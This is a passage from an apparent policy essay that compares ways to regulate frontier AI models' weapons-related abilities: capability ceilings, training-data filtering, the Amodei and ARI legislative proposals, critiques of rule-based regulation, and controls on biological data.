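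The ceiling rule in section 1 has the same gap, since it forbids only release. A company could keep a model far above level L for its own use, and staff could misuse it or thieves could steal it. The filtering rule would cover that model because it applies before pretraining, whether or not the company plans a release. To close the gap, a ceiling would have to apply to internal use as well, or at least trigger much stronger security for any model that exceeds it. Illinois has moved in this direction with a law that covers development, although the main disclosures there and in California are still due when a company deploys a new or substantially changed model.

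The US government has no general law of this kind but has intervened anyway. CSIS reports that an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give officials access to models before release. Five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to pre-release tests. Also in June, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. By August, the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria", according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

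When officials ban a model's release without publishing their criteria, the ban has the force of a capability ceiling but few of its advantages. Developers cannot design a model to stay under a limit they don't know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. It makes sense to keep test questions secret, for the reasons in section 6, but keeping the limit secret removes the main benefit of a performance standard, which is that a firm knows the required result and can look for the cheapest way to reach it.

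### Amodei's outline

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

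The power to block training is the part closest to the ceiling rule, and it could take effect earlier, before a dangerous model exists for anyone to steal. But officials cannot test a finished model before it is trained, so they would have to test partly trained versions or predict the finished model's abilities from its predecessors and the planned training. As Section 1 explained, predictions are a weaker basis for a performance standard than measurements. The waiting period is more like compulsory filtering, because it requires a fixed precaution regardless of how the model scores.

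David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He has a point about incentives, because a company that already pays for extensive testing benefits when its rivals have to pay too. But, as with scrubbers, we can't judge whether a rule would work from a company's interest in it. The criticism would be most serious if small competitors had to pay the same costs, which is a reason for the government to pay for tests.

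### ARI's federal floor

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a more detailed plan in August 2026. A developer would write its own safety framework, as under the state laws, but the framework would have to meet minimum federal standards. It would cover five areas, including chemical and biological threats and offensive hacking. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and which behaviour or test result would require it to respond. A regulator would decide whether these thresholds were adequate and periodically update the minimum standards.

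This would move the EU's approach somewhat closer to a performance standard. Developers would still propose the limits, but a regulator that did its job would reject weak ones. Government staff would test the models and inspect the company's practices, with a permanent team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. ARI wants both because they catch different failures. Testing can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran a test it had promised.

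Private evaluators could take over part of this work later, if enough good ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no evaluator could depend too heavily on one client. In the final phase, the developer would choose one evaluator for each risk and the government would assign another. These precautions are meant to keep evaluators from competing by lowering their standards, as happened when New Zealand's builders could choose who certified their work. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself to compare its results with the evaluators'.

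The plan includes an emergency power to halt the development or use of a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could also recall closed models from service, but not open-weight ones, so preventing harm from open-weight models would depend almost entirely on applying the ordinary standards before release.

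ARI would apply the rules only to a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Like the small-company exemptions in section 5, these thresholds have the weakness that they would not cover a company that cheaply retrained a powerful open-weight model. ARI acknowledges that computation is an imperfect measure of capability and wants the regulator to replace it eventually. Until then, a developer's open-weight model would at least need to be tested for what such a company could do with it.

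Another provision forbids the regulator to accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. This could prevent the kind of reversal that tripled the selenium limit in 2020, but it is hard to apply when the test changes. If a regulator replaced a multiple-choice test with a trial on biology students, it could not easily show whether a ceiling of 40 percent on the new test was stricter than 40 percent on the old one. It would have to run both tests on the same models for a while and use the results to set the new ceiling.

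ARI would not protect developers from lawsuits just because they complied. That keeps some pressure on companies to do more than the minimum, but it gives them less certainty than the approved method in section 7, which treats following a published filtering specification as meeting the ceiling.

### The argument that AI is too varied

Coglianese and Crum would reject both illustrative clauses as the main way to regulate AI. They argue that rules generalise, so a regulator needs a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons it understands. AI systems differ in their structure, training data and uses, all of which keep changing. Their harms also vary, and the article's examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, social media's part in a girl's suicide, and a hiring program that favoured men. No single required design or uniform test could deal with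 all of these.

One of their examples is a good argument against the filtering rule in particular. If a law forbade developers to use race as a variable, a model might still discriminate by learning from postcodes, which correlate with race. Similarly, a capable model might reconstruct some of what a filter removed.

The variety of AI models and their uses is a much weaker objection to a test for weapons-related ability, because the test covers a narrow hazard. A regulator checking whether a model can help a person grow a virus has little reason to care whether it also drafts contracts or tutors children. Coglianese and Crum allow for something similar. They would still expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the ordinary test for brakes, and they accept that a regulator might require a chatbot to respond in a specified way, such as giving details of a crisis line, when a user asks how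 to harm themselves.

Whether their exception extends to weapons depends on whether the harm or the route to it has to be well specified, since only the harm is clear. The crisis-line rule specifies one response to one kind of request, and an inspector could check it quickly. An attacker seeking a pathogen might rephrase the request, fine-tune the model, supply the right papers or give the job to an agent. A uniform test could cover only the routes its writers knew about, so the regulator would have to keep adding to it.

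The small number of developers also weakens the argument. Governments use management-based rules for food processors partly because they cannot study every plant. An AI regulator might oversee only a dozen frontier companies. It could visit each one, learn how its models were trained and adapt the elicitation to those models, while keeping the same limit for all. But once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can produce a new version, and no regulator could test every version. For open-weight models, release is therefore the last point at which a uniform test is practical.

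Rapid change is a better reason for caution. It is a strong objection to a statute that names a filtering method or a particular set of questions, but a weaker one to a statute that requires a test and lets a regulator revise it, as the derived ceiling in section 5 would.

Management-based rules also depend on measurement. Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that such rules reduced toxic air pollution in American states and illness from contaminated food. Researchers could find these effects by counting emissions and illnesses, but they cannot count the attacks that an AI safety plan prevented. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may produce their plans as a formality unless someone audits them. Without a capability test, an auditor could easily mistake a well-written plan for an effective one. A regulator that used management-based rules to address biological weapons would therefore soon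 need much of the testing that a capability ceiling requires.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* recommends that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping AI systems safe and secure, and closely monitor how they do so. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build up their own expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as knowledge improves. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality.

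The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and according to the paper, a government might prefer more detailed rules if some were wrong. Several still hold for weapons-related knowledge: the risks are changing quickly, safety methods such as filtering are immature, developers are best placed to improve them, and companies' interests differ from the public's. The assumption that regulators lack expertise and access has weakened since 2024, because the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart now test leading models. Their results on Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor were more informative than much of what Moonshot published.

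The paper also allows requirements to become specific at different times. On the evidence so far, regulators could write detailed rules for testing sooner than for filtering. They could specify the tools, attempts and fine-tuning that every test must include, and revise them each year. A general duty could cover the choice of safeguard until a method had worked on large models. California, New York and the EU have so far set only general duties for both, and ARI's minimum standards would be a reasonable next step.

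The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, also favours regulating how AI performs, which suits a capability ceiling better than a filtering mandate. But a performance standard for weapons-related ability would be heavier regulation than people who make this argument often have in mind. To be credible after the diesel cases, it would have to include secret test questions, independent testers and the power to stop a release.

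### Controlling data at the source

Other proposals would control the data instead of the model. A 2026 proposal for "biosecurity data levels" would grade biological data by how much dangerous ability it could give an AI model, and restrict access more tightly at higher levels. The levels resemble the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling pathogens. Whoever produces or holds the data would have to protect it, whereas the filtering rule puts the whole duty on the AI developer.

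This has two advantages over filtering. Specialists could grade a dataset once, so developers would not have to rely on their own classifiers to identify the hazardous parts. Access controls would also make it harder to use the data for fine-tuning or to put it in a prompt, the two main ways around a filter.

The controls would do little about material that is already public, such as papers on PubMed. The proposal is therefore more promising for new experimental results, especially large datasets containing information that a specialised biology model could not learn from existing papers. Scientists would bear most of the burden, through slower access and more paperwork, and vaccine research often needs the same data.

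Graded data could also make some of the filtering rule's wording more precise. "Any text that could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon" is too vague for an inspector to apply consistently, but a ban on training with datasets above a given level would be fairly easy to check. The ban would not cover ungraded text, which makes up most of a web-scale corpus, so a developer could exclude every restricted dataset and still train on a blog post that described the same result.
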